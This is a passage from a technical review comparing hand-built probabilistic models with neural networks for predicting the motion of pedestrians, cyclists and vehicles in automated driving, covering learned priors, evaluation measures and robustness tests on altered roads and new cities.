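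The method only requires a program that can generate data. The dynamic Bayesian network for cyclists could serve as that program, and so could a traffic simulator whose probability density nobody can write down. But the network's match with exact updating holds on average over datasets that the prior produces. For example, a network trained on a million kerbs drawn from the overconfident prior Beta(2, 998) has probably never received a dataset in which ten of 200 pedestrians step out, so its output need not be close to the 1% that exact updating would give.

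### TabPFN and its successors

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied the method to tables of any kind. To simulate each table, a program draws a random causal graph, assigns a random function to every arrow and sends random noise through the graph. Some nodes become the table's columns and one becomes the outcome to predict. The researchers trained their network, TabPFN, on about 100 million such tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

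They then compared it with established methods on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 1 for the best. On the classification datasets, TabPFN scored 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat competitors that had been tuned for four hours. It did as well with half the training rows as the next best method did with all of them.

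The underlying measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it did not. Dividing every predicted probability by ten would not change this area, but it would make a car that brakes when the predicted probability exceeds 0.1% brake much less often. These scores therefore do not show that TabPFN's small probabilities are safe to act on.

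TabPFN's prior also describes how tables arise, and contains nothing about traffic. Given 50 rows of measurements, nothing in the prior favours a rate near 2% over one near 40%. An engineer who knows the rate has to correct the output or train a new network on simulated kerbs. Speed is another obstacle. With 10,000 rows of training data, one prediction took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

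The first TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer Prior Labs' report on the version released in September, gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks the new models first on seven benchmarks. On TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets, the best of them won 96% of comparisons with the strongest conventional rival but only 57% of those with the strongest competing pretrained model. This best model is a variant that uses extra computation for each prediction, and Prior Labs keeps its workings secret. The standard version ranked first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which is more relevant to safety than a ranking measure because it scores whole predicted distributions for numerical outcomes.

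TabPFN-3.5's remaining weaknesses matter for context prediction. In the BeyondArena benchmark, some test cases come from a group that is absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, and others come from a later period. For a car, the equivalent would be a new junction or next winter's traffic. Carefully tuned combinations of ordinary networks still did best on both kinds of data and on large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched them once Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs had added more grouped data to its simulated tables after earlier results on this benchmark exposed the weakness, so the improved scores are a less independent test than the first ones were.

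Results from outside the company are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, on clinical data. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart dataset, but these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On two intensive-care databases, it scored lower than XGBoost, 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792, and these differences are well outside that variation. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reaches the conclusion in its title. This kind of general prior seems to help most with small tables, and even there the advantage depends on the data.

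### A Bayesian model distilled into a network

A prior can also be much more specific. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) starts from a Bayesian model of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model's prior favours languages with short definitions.

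McCoy and Griffiths transferred this preference to a recurrent neural network in 25,000 episodes. In each episode, they drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. The resulting starting weights let the network learn simple languages quickly.

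They tested the network with the distilled prior on 56 formal languages, using between 1 and 10,000 strings from each. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. Training the network with the distilled prior took at most five minutes per language, compared with between one minute and seven days for the Bayesian model.

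Unlike the Bayesian model, the network could also learn from millions of words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The preprint (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) reports the results as perplexity, roughly the number of words the network is choosing between. With all the text, the distilled prior reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. With one thirty-second of the text and a smaller network, it reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. Schlauch and colleagues' traffic rule also helped most when data were scarce.

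*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network has a Bayesian prior. A prior in the usual sense is part of the training objective and affects every step of training. This network is trained on the ordinary loss, and only its starting weights differ from those of a standard network. When McCoy and Griffiths had 10 or 100 strings from a language, they trained for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the loss on the training strings fell but the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many possible strings. As in the example of the 50 pedestrians at the kerb, the prediction depended partly on the length of training.

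They also object to the original score, which counts only the 25 most frequent strings. Their clearest test uses a language in which a run of As must be followed by equally many Bs. They checked how long the strings could get before the network put the end in the wrong place.

| Training strings | Longest run of As in training | Original score (1 is perfect) | Longest run with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|
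| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian model learned the rule from 1,000 strings and got every length right. The network generalised well beyond the lengths it was trained on, but it had not learned to count, and more data did not help. Only about two strings in ten million in this language have more than 38 As, so failing on them barely affects the average score. A predictor of dangerous swerves could fail in the same way, scoring excellently on average without having learned the rule that matters in the rarest cases.

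The three methods store the prior in different places. Distillation puts it in the initial weights, where longer training can erase it. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues put it in the loss, so it keeps its influence however long training runs. A prior-data fitted network stores it in weights that are no longer updated, and takes new data only as input.

### Asking a language model for a prior

Large language models might replace the expert who supplies a prior, because they learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text that cover medicine, engineering and road accidents. *AutoElicit* (2024) prompts a language model for Gaussian distributions over the parameters of a linear model, uses a mixture of these as the prior, and then updates it on real data by Bayes' rule. Experts can add what they know to the prompt in ordinary sentences, which should take less training than the usual elicitation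 methods. In *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression* (2025), Riegler, Hellton and colleagues gave three language models, including Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a long prompt with instructions to suggest priors and then verify and reflect on their choices.

This approach has an advantage over every other method in this section because the prior is a formula. If a language model proposed Beta(2, 998) for the kerb, an engineer could see that it has the weight of 1,000 observations and ask what justifies it. The language model is also not used once the system is running, so the final predictor can be a small model that engineers can inspect.

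However, combining many answers from one language model does not make the prior better supported, because those answers are even less independent than the judgements of experts who have read the same accident report. The network may also have been trained on a published version of the data that will update the prior. If Beta(2, 98) already reflects the 50 uneventful pedestrians, updating on them again lowers the estimate from 2% to 1.3% without new evidence. A test on a well-known public dataset could therefore make such priors look better than they would be at a new kerb.

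### Whether language models update correctly

A developer could instead give the observations to the language model and ask for the prediction directly. The quality of the prediction then depends on how well the model updates on those observations. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, gives a theoretical reason to expect language models to update well. Text comes from many sources with different hidden properties, so to predict the next word well, a model must estimate which properties apply and update that estimate with each further word.

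The review also describes two requirements that a truly Bayesian predictor must meet. One is the martingale property: the expected prediction after the next observation equals the current prediction. In the kerb example, after 50 pedestrians have passed without stepping out, the probability that the next one steps out is 2/150. The probability rises to 3/151 if that pedestrian steps out and falls to 2/151 otherwise. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average exactly 2/150. If a predictor fails this test, its own probabilities imply that its next prediction will be higher or lower on average, so its current prediction should already have been adjusted in that direction.

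The other requirement, exchangeability, means that predictions do not depend on the order of the observations when that order carries no information. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass these tests, and their predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt. A car that relied on such a model could brake or overtake depending on how a program had sorted the same 50 records. Müller and colleagues prevented this fault by giving their network no information about the position of a data point, so reordering the data cannot change its output.

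Researchers have also tried to train language models to update properly by using a Bayesian model's answers as the training target. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature Communications* that this "Bayesian teaching" enables probabilistic reasoning. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probabilistic programs, which can generate many practice problems. This approach resembles prior-data fitted networks, which also learn to update from simulated cases.

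*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points to a limit of such training. Correct updating does not make the starting beliefs correct. At the junction where one cyclist in ten turns left, a raised arm should give an 87% probability of a turn. Suppose a language model applies Bayes' rule perfectly but uses a figure of 10% for how many cyclists who ride on also raise an arm, when the correct figure is 1%. Its answer will be 40%, and a developer who tests only the arithmetic would not find the error.

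### What a learned prior leaves open

These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks cannot take in prior knowledge. Where researchers could compute the exact Bayesian answer, a trained network came very close to it. Ordinary networks also often start with knowledge from other tasks, because pretraining is common. However, pretraining on photographs teaches a network what a pedestrian looks like, but not how often pedestrians step into the road.

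An engineer cannot read such a prior off the network's weights and has to infer it from the predictions. Suppose a prior-data fitted network predicts a 2% chance of an event at a kerb with no observations, and 1.33% after 50 pedestrians pass without the event. If its prior is a Beta distribution with weight W, then 2% × W / (W + 50) = 1.33%, so W is about 100. This works for one rate, but with ten inputs there are too many possible datasets to test them all. If a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, no single prior would explain all its predictions.

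The prior may also be wrong for the place where the network is used. If simulated cyclists never turn left without a signal when a car is close behind, a network trained on them has as little basis for predicting such a turn as a probability table with a zero entry for it. Widening the prior, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do, lets new data correct it sooner. But they choose how much to widen it using held-out data from the new task, and a developer who relies on a prior usually has few recordings to set aside.

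Finally, the pretraining data may include the test data. Public driving datasets are widely available, so a network pretrained on internet data could have learned scenes later used to evaluate it. Hollmann and colleagues give such overlap as one reason for using only synthetic tables. Other developers have since gone back to real data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists Real-TabPFN, which is trained on simulated tables and then on real data. If a predictor was pretrained on real data, its developer would have to test it on recordings made after that data was collected, preferably at junctions that no public dataset covers.

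## Comparing the two kinds of predictor on the same data

Both kinds of predictor can hold prior knowledge, so an engineer choosing between them also needs to know which predicts better. A test can show this only if the researchers give both models the same inputs, train them with equal care and score them with the same measure.

### Giving both models the same chance

If a DBN receives the output of an arm detector while a network receives only the cyclist's positions, any advantage the DBN has in predicting turns may come from the detector. *FlowATC* (2026), on predicting the paths of aircraft, avoids this problem by giving every model in its tests the same 43 observed positions and having it predict the same 43 later ones.

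Unequal training can also decide which model predicts better. Kooij and colleagues used labelled frames to estimate each probability in the original cyclist DBN separately, so the model as a whole was not tuned to predict well, whereas networks always are. Pool and colleagues therefore changed both models before comparing them. They gave their RNN the three cues that the DBN already used (the distance to the intersection, the time until the car would overtake and the arm detector's score). They then trained the DBN like the RNN, by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood of the cyclist's position, averaged over predictions from one to 16 frames ahead.

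The RNN cannot handle frames in which the cyclist's position is missing, so both models received smoothed tracks. A DBN can skip the update step for such frames, so smoothing removed one of its advantages. Smoothing usually draws on later frames as well, which may have given both models a little information about what the cyclist did next. The models' outputs still differed, with the RNN predicting a single bell-shaped distribution and the DBN a mixture of four.

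### Distance error and log-likelihood

Pool and colleagues scored each prediction by its log-likelihood and by its distance error, which is the distance between the mean of the predicted distribution and the cyclist's actual position.

The two measures can rank the same predictors in opposite order. Suppose one cyclist in ten turns left and is 3.5 metres to the left after one second, while the other nine ride exactly straight on. Predictor A always centres its prediction on the straight path, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Predictor B puts 90% of its probability in that same peak and 10% in an equally narrow one at 3.5 metres to the left. The mean of B's distribution is 0.35 metres to the left, where no cyclist rides.

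| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error, cyclist rides on | 0 m | 0.35 m |
| Distance error, cyclist turns | 3.5 m | 3.15 m |
| Average distance error | 0.35 m | 0.63 m |
| Log-likelihood, cyclist rides on | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Log-likelihood, cyclist turns | −67.8 | −2.0 |
| Average log-likelihood | −6.5 | −0.04 |

Predictor A scores better on distance even though it assigns almost no probability to the turn, and a car that relied on A would overtake every time. Predictor B assigns the correct probabilities and scores better on log-likelihood.

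Many researchers use a third measure, the best-of-k score, which lets a predictor propose k paths and counts only the one closest to what happened. This score ignores probabilities, so a predictor that names both positions in the example has a best-of-two error of zero whether it gives the turn a 10% or a 0.01% chance. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, cite theoretical work suggesting that a model tuned for this score learns the square root of the true density. In the example, that would turn 90% and 10% into 75% and 25% after rescaling. They also object that a car that takes many candidate paths into account may brake because one improbable path leads a pedestrian into the road.

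Log-likelihood has drawbacks too. One confident miss can dominate an average, as the −67.8 does here, and a predictor can improve its score by describing movements that do not matter to the car. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second drawback with an invented pedestrian who approaches a zebra crossing and has three likely ways to continue. Log-likelihood favoured the true distribution, whereas distance error favoured a prediction with a single peak. But log-likelihood also penalised a prediction that was right about the crossing and wrong only about where on the pavement the pedestrian would walk.

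Herman and colleagues at Bosch propose a measure closer to the car's decision. They define a comfort zone that covers the next three seconds of the car's path, or 42 metres at 50 km/h. They chose three seconds based on 2,238 recorded crossings, in which the median smallest time gap between car and pedestrian was 2.84 seconds. The predictor must predict whether a pedestrian will be inside the zone. The researchers set the alarm threshold to give a fixed false alarm rate for each prediction time, from 2.5% at one second ahead to 15% at four seconds, and then measure the share of real intrusions that the predictor catches.

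This score suits the task better than an average distance, but it does not measure calibration. If a predictor divided all its probabilities by ten, the threshold would drop by the same factor and the score would not change, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.1% would behave very differently.

### The cyclist experiment

Pool and colleagues tested both models on each of their 51 recordings in turn. Each time, they trained the models only on the normal cases among the other recordings, then predicted the cyclist in the one left out. The scores cover predictions one second ahead, made in the roughly two seconds around the point where a cyclist turned or could have turned.

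| Model | Log-likelihood | Distance error | Error, turning | Error, straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN with all three cues | 0.81 | 33 cm | 34 cm | 31 cm |
| DBN, labelled start, trained | −0.12 | 33 cm | 39 cm | 23 cm |
| DBN, expert start, trained | −0.20 | 31 cm | – | – |
| Original DBN, untrained | −1.53 | – | 64 cm | 25 cm |

The RNN and the trained DBN perform equally well when measured by distance. The DBN is better for cyclists who ride straight on, because its designers gave it a motion model that fits them, and worse for those who turn. The RNN is clearly better when measured by log-likelihood. It assigned a probability density to the cyclist's actual position that was, on average (geometric mean), about 2.5 times as high as the trained DBN's.

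Pool and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the DBN's excessive uncertainty. As a rough estimate, the excess could be equivalent to stretching a correct bell-shaped distribution by a factor of 2.4 in both directions, which would lower the log-likelihood by as much as the gap between the two models. Such stretching would tend to cause needless braking. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a cyclist expected on the straight path has about three chances in ten million of ending up more than 1.5 metres to the left. Stretching the distribution raises that probability to almost 2%, far above a braking threshold of 0.1%.

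The RNN also reacted earlier. For turning cyclists, both models' scores dipped when the predictions first reached past the start of the turn. The RNN's score recovered about ten frames before the turn became visible, while the DBN's recovered only when the turn began. In that 0.6 seconds, a car at 30 km/h travels over 5 metres. The cues and positions evidently contained information about the coming turn that the DBN's structure did not capture. Pool and colleagues therefore consider both models useful in development, the RNN for testing whether a cue helps and the DBN for testing whether the designers' assumptions hold.

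The quality of the training mattered more than the type of model. Training raised the DBN's log-likelihood by 1.41, while the gap between the trained models was 0.93. The RNN was just as sensitive to how it was trained. Its score fell from 0.81 to −5.85 when its inputs were not scaled to a common range. The researchers also reset the network's internal state at random during training so that it could not recognise a recording from its first few frames, and without this step the score was −0.61. Either omission would have left the RNN with a lower score than the DBN.

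People had supplied much of the knowledge this network needed, so its success with so few recordings does not necessarily contradict the expectation that networks need more data than models with built-in knowledge. They had chosen three relevant cues out of everything a camera records, and the network received each one as a single number. Its distance error was 49 cm without any cues and 34 or 35 cm with one or two. The network also predicted changes in position, which it added to the cyclist's last known position, so it did not have to learn that bicycles move continuously. The experiment shows that a small network can use well-chosen inputs better than a hand-built DBN, but not that it could have found those inputs itself from 51 recordings.

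Both models gave low probability to cyclists who behaved against their cues, for example by turning without a signal in a critical situation. The RNN with all three cues had the lowest log-likelihood of all the RNN versions for these cyclists, so its higher average score came with worse predictions of some of the most dangerous turns. Pool and colleagues expected the low probabilities and take them as evidence that both models use the cues.

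The researchers conclude that a learned representation is preferable if performance is the only concern and enough data are available, but they consider hand-built representations suitable for safety-critical uses in which people need to understand why a model behaves as it does. The DBN took 10 milliseconds per frame and the RNN took 4, both fast enough for a car.

The staged recordings limit how far these results apply, because each test cyclist rode in the same kind of situation as the training cyclists. A cyclist who hesitates, wobbles or changes plan might affect the two models differently.

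### A simple rule that beat the networks

A much simpler hand-built model has also beaten networks. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a model that predicts a pedestrian's motion by repeating the last observed step. It needs no training. Its only prior knowledge is the assumption that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction, which is also the starting point for each motion mode of the cyclist DBN.

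The researchers compared the models on ETH and UCY, two small public datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five places such as university campuses and shopping streets. Each model received up to 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers trained each network on four places and tested it on the fifth. The constant-velocity model had an average distance error of 0.39 metres over the predicted path, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two leading networks and 0.99 metres for a basic recurrent network. Assuming constant acceleration instead of constant velocity raised the error to 0.84 metres.

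Most of the rule's lead over the best network came from one place, outside a hotel, where the rule's error was 0.27 metres and the network's was 0.47 metres. Over the other four places, their errors averaged 0.42 and 0.43 metres. Schöller and colleagues found that the networks had learned the usual walking direction as a prior, although they were given no information about the surroundings. This prior was wrong for the hotel, where most people walked up or down on the map, while most people in the other places walked left or right.

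The researchers described movements relative to the pedestrian instead of by map coordinates, and rotated the training paths at random. The error of a simple feed-forward network fell from 1.59 to 0.30 metres at the hotel, and its average error over all five places fell from 0.74 to 0.42 metres, close to that of the constant-velocity model. Rotation supplies prior knowledge through the data, in this case that walking works the same way in every compass direction. The networks had done badly because they lacked knowledge that a developer could add in a few lines of code.

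Schöller and colleagues also asked why the networks gained nothing from their extra inputs. Cutting the observed history to a single step did not increase the error. Adding the past movements of the 12 nearest pedestrians increased it from 0.42 to 0.47 metres for the feed-forward network. Even giving the network the neighbours' true future paths, which are unavailable to a real car, did not improve the average error. The researchers infer that interactions between pedestrians either cannot be predicted or hardly affect most paths.

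That inference is weak for a safety function because it covers only most paths. If one pedestrian in a hundred swerves by 2 metres to avoid someone, predicting every swerve perfectly would lower the average error by at most 2 centimetres, which random differences between training runs could hide.

### Looking at the worst errors

Kerscher, Müller and Ludwig (2022), in *Assessing the lack of context knowledge for a pedestrian predicting neural network*, trained a recurrent network on pedestrians' movements alone and picked out the cases with the largest errors. Because the data came from video, they could see what had happened around each pedestrian. They sorted the influences they found into categories, estimated how important each was for prediction, and retrained a network with additional context. They report that the added context improved its predictions.

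Retraining is essential to this method because anyone who watches a video after the fact can find a plausible reason why a pedestrian stopped, whether or not it was the real one. If the network predicts other pedestrians better once it receives that information, the improvement supports the explanation. Engineers can also use the method to identify which knowledge is worth encoding, which is equally useful for adding a missing variable to a DBN or a missing input to a network.

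### Newer networks and larger datasets

Several groups have since repeated the comparison with constant velocity using newer networks. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five networks from 2018 to 2022 on the same two datasets. When each network could propose 20 paths, all five beat the constant-velocity model. The best, AgentFormer, had an error of 0.23 metres, compared with 0.52 metres for the constant-velocity model. When each network could propose only one path, none of them beat the constant-velocity model, and AgentFormer came second to last.

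The best-of-20 comparison is unfair because the rule makes only one prediction. Schöller and colleagues had already tested a version that makes 20, by adding random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees to the walking direction. This reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, although the random angles added no information about pedestrians. Social GAN, a leading network at the time, had an error of 0.32 metres.

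When Uhlemann and colleagues examined individual predictions, they found that standing pedestrians caused most of the networks' disadvantage, because the networks tended to predict that these pedestrians would walk off. Every model failed in their example of a pedestrian who changes between standing and walking. Uhlemann and colleagues expected the constant-velocity model to do much worse in real traffic, where such changes are common.

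Zabolotnii and colleagues tested this expectation with recordings from an automated car in Tartu, Estonia. They replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor data through the car's software, so the predictors' inputs contained real detection and tracking errors. When each predictor made one prediction, the constant-velocity model again beat all four networks. When the networks could make five, the best one had an error of 1.13 metres, compared with 1.61 metres for the constant-velocity model, which still made only one.

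However, the researchers used networks that others had already trained on different datasets, because the Tartu tracks contained too many errors to train on. The test therefore measures how well these networks transfer to a new city and new sensors as much as how well they predict. The network that used a map did worst, perhaps because what it had learned from the old maps did not suit the new ones.

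A network with enough suitable training data did beat the constant-velocity rule. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extracted more than a million pedestrian samples from Argoverse 2, a large collection of city traffic recordings. Their network has only 140,000 parameters. It receives one second of movement, the nearest road users and the surrounding map, and predicts one path for the next six seconds. Its average error was 0.61 metres, compared with 0.72 metres for the constant-velocity rule, the least accurate model in the test.

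| Test | Data | Time ahead | Error, constant velocity | Error, best network with one path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schöller and colleagues | ETH and UCY, 1,950 pedestrians | 4.8 s | 0.39 m | 0.44 m |
| Uhlemann and colleagues, 2023 | ETH and UCY | 4.8 s | 0.52 m | 0.56 m |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Tartu, over 4 hours of driving | 4.8 s | 1.61 m | 1.75 m |
| Uhlemann and colleagues, 2024 | Argoverse 2, over a million samples | 6 s | 0.72 m | 0.61 m |

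Errors are comparable only within a row. Even on the same two datasets, the constant-velocity model had an error of 0.39 metres in one study and 0.52 in the other. One likely reason is that Schöller and colleagues included pedestrians who left the scene after less than 4.8 seconds, and errors are smaller over shorter periods.

More recent work has found similar results. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to write and improve prediction rules. On ETH and UCY, most hand-written rules more complex than constant velocity did worse than variants of constant velocity. The best evolved rule beat several older networks but not MoFlow, a specialised network from 2025, although these were again best-of-20 scores. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) compared a learned traffic model with three constant-speed baselines that follow the lane. The learned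 model predicted vehicles better at every horizon up to ten seconds. But a baseline that estimated speed from a longer stretch of the past came much closer at the longer horizons, so a comparison with only a weaker baseline would have exaggerated the learned model's lead.

Constant velocity therefore no longer matches networks trained on plenty of suitable traffic data, although on Argoverse 2 a million samples and a map reduced the error by only 11 centimetres. None of these later tests included a probabilistic model with context, such as the cyclist DBN. They show that networks can beat the simplest possible prior knowledge, but not how networks would compare on large datasets with a model that contains more prior knowledge.

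### How data, time and measure change the gap

The amount of data alone does not predict which model wins. An RNN won with 51 cyclists, several networks lost with almost two thousand pedestrians, and another won with a million samples. The similarity between training and test situations explains more. The test cyclists rode in the same staged situation as the training cyclists, while Schöller and colleagues tested in a place the networks had never seen. A large dataset helps partly because it contains more kinds of street, so what the network has learned is more likely to hold on a new one. *Snapshot* also describes each scene relative to the pedestrian's position and heading, so its network does not have to learn from its million samples that compass directions are irrelevant.

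Context becomes more valuable the further ahead a model predicts. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second stops immediately, a constant-velocity prediction is wrong by 1.4 metres after one second and by 6.7 metres after 4.8 seconds. Herman and colleagues measured this effect on inner-city traffic in southern Germany. They trained networks on about 42,500 pedestrian tracks and tested them on 500. One network received only the pedestrian's past movement, while another also received head and body direction, the distance to the car and a map.

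| Time ahead | Intrusions caught, motion only | Intrusions caught, all context | Distance error, motion only | Distance error, all context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 96.1% | 98.5% | 0.53 m | 0.47 m |
| 2 s | 84.6% | 93.5% | 1.10 m | 0.95 m |
| 3 s | 85.4% | 92.7% | 1.73 m | 1.47 m |
| 4 s | 82.6% | 93.3% | 2.48 m | 2.12 m |

Context reduced the share of missed intrusions by about 60% at both one second (from 3.9% to 1.5%) and four seconds (from 17.4% to 6.7%). A miss at one second is more dangerous, because the car has hardly any time left to correct it. Herman and colleagues call the benefit of context at one second minor, which is true in terms of distance, where it is 6 centimetres compared with 36 at four seconds. The estimates are uncertain with only 500 test tracks, but they don't support leaving context out of short predictions.

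The choice of measure affects which knowledge seems worth including. For predictions four seconds ahead, the network with all the context had the best log-likelihood. Beyond the pedestrian's movement and the map, however, adding head direction, body direction and distance to the car did not significantly increase the share of intrusions caught. An engineer would therefore have reason to build a head-direction detector for this task only if judging by log-likelihood. Herman and colleagues caution that they had few labelled head and body directions to train on, so more labels might change that result.

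## Testing predictors in rare and changed situations

A predictor's average score reveals little about how it performs in dangerous situations, because these are so rare in test sets that even large errors barely change the average. Scoring the rare cases separately helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose a test set of 10,000 pedestrians includes three who run into the road from behind a parked van. Anticipating all three proves little, because a predictor that misses 60% of such pedestrians would still do so in 6% of tests. A predictor would have to anticipate about 30 out of 30 to rule out a miss rate above 10% with reasonable confidence.

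Prior knowledge should matter most in these situations, since a network has few or no examples of them to learn from. To test this, researchers need more rare cases than ordinary recordings contain. Some alter recorded scenes or test a predictor in a new city. Others study weather forecasting, which has far larger archives. Reports on real collisions add a few cases that developers had not anticipated.

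### Bending the road ahead

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested whether networks that predict a vehicle's path use the map they receive. They took scenes from Argoverse, a collection of recordings from Pittsburgh and Miami. The networks observe a vehicle for two seconds and predict its path for the next three. The researchers left the road behind the vehicle unchanged and bent the road in front of it. With the x-axis pointing in the direction of travel, each point (x, y) on the map moves to:

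(x, y + f(x − 5))

The function f is zero for negative inputs, so the road changes only beyond x = 5 metres. The new road has a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples, depending on f.

Some of these roads would be impossible to drive at the recorded speed. The researchers therefore calculated the highest possible speed from the friction coefficient μ, the acceleration of gravity g and the radius R of the tightest bend:

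v = √(μ × g × R)

With their friction coefficient of 0.7, a vehicle can take a bend with a radius of 20 metres at up to 42 km/h. If a vehicle had exceeded the limit for the bend, they slowed its recorded approach. They then searched for the alteration of each scene that put the largest share of a network's predicted points off the road. The table shows how often at least one predicted point was off the road.

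| Predictor | Original scenes | Single turn | Two turns | Ripples | Worst alteration found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF (network) | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| LaneGCN (network) | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| WIMP (network) | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| Lane-following rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are failure rates on the worst bends the search could find, so the networks would do better on an average unfamiliar road. But their scores on the original scenes did not reveal the problem. Bahari and colleagues suspect that a vehicle's past movement usually shows where it is going, so a network can predict well without relying much on the map. Bending the road removes that clue. The researchers also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real places that resembled the altered scenes, and found some where LaneGCN again predicted a path off the road.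 They give examples but no failure rate, so it is unclear how common such places are.

The lane-following rule's perfect score is weak evidence of accurate prediction, because the test checks only whether the prediction stays on the road, and the rule keeps to the centre of the lane within the limits of the vehicle's steering. Its prediction would pass even if the real vehicle had turned into a driveway. Still, the rule's one assumption, that vehicles follow the road, worked on roads of every shape, and the networks had not reliably learned it from a large dataset.

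Further training on a mixture of original and altered scenes reduced LaneGCN's failure rate from 66% to 46%. Its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres, so an engineer comparing the two versions by this ordinary test score could not have told which was safer.

### Building the road into the predictor

Later designs that built the shape of the road into the prediction did much better. *Stay on Track* (2023) puts an existing network inside a wrapper that describes each position by its distance along the road and its sideways distance from it. In these coordinates a bend looks like a straight road, so the network doesn't have to handle an unfamiliar shape. The wrapper reduced off-road predictions by more than 90% in the test by Bahari and colleagues.

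*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the road's boundaries to guide the predicted path. It tests this approach on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, altered with the same three kinds of bend at varying strengths. Of the paths predicted by HPTR, a network without this guidance, 66% left the road, compared with 1.0% for the guided network. The remaining errors came from small inaccuracies in smoothing the boundaries.

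Penalties for leaving the road helped less. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), bending the roads in nuScenes raised the off-road score of the Wayformer network from 2.73 to 8.89. After training with an off-road penalty, the score rose from 1.58 to 7.41. The penalty therefore lowered the off-road score by 42% on the original roads but only 17% on the bent ones. On Argoverse 2, it lowered the score by about 59% on both, so its effect on new roads depends on the data. These scores are averages over different bends, so they are not comparable with the worst-case rates in the table.

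All these tests gave the predictor a correct map of the altered road. If roadworks shift a lane and the map is not updated, a predictor that always follows the map will keep its predicted paths inside the old lane. A network that relies mainly on how vehicles have been moving might do better.

### Moving to another city or dataset

Altered scenes change only the road, whereas a new city also changes the traffic and often the sensors. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) notes that public competitions score predictors on data from the same source as the training data, and instead tests networks across two large datasets, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion. Networks generalised better when they were trained with data augmentation (adding modified copies of the training examples) and when they represented paths as polynomials. A low-degree polynomial can only describe a smooth path, so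 this representation builds in the knowledge that vehicles do not jump or zigzag.

*STEP* (2025) used rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts, to test networks trained only on Argoverse 2. They did substantially worse on every measure than networks trained on rounD. ADAPT generally did best without any new training. Wayformer and FJMP had performed about equally well on Argoverse 2, but FJMP generalised much worse to the roundabouts, so Argoverse 2 scores would not have been a reliable basis for choosing between these networks for a new city.

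Training on a little local data largely solved the problem. Networks trained on Argoverse 2 and then on a small part of rounD performed about as well as networks trained on rounD from scratch, and sometimes better. This fits the earlier evidence that pretraining can be a useful prior when there is little data from the new task. However, a small local sample will contain few of the rare events that differ between the two places, so good average scores after such training still do not show that the networks predict those events well.

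Transfer tests also tend to change several things at once. *COTTA* (2026) studies transfer from Argoverse 2 to recordings that two vehicles made on fixed routes in Daejeon and Sejong, South Korea. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of past movement, while the Korean data provides only two. If a network does worse on the Korean data, the cause could be the different traffic or the shorter history.

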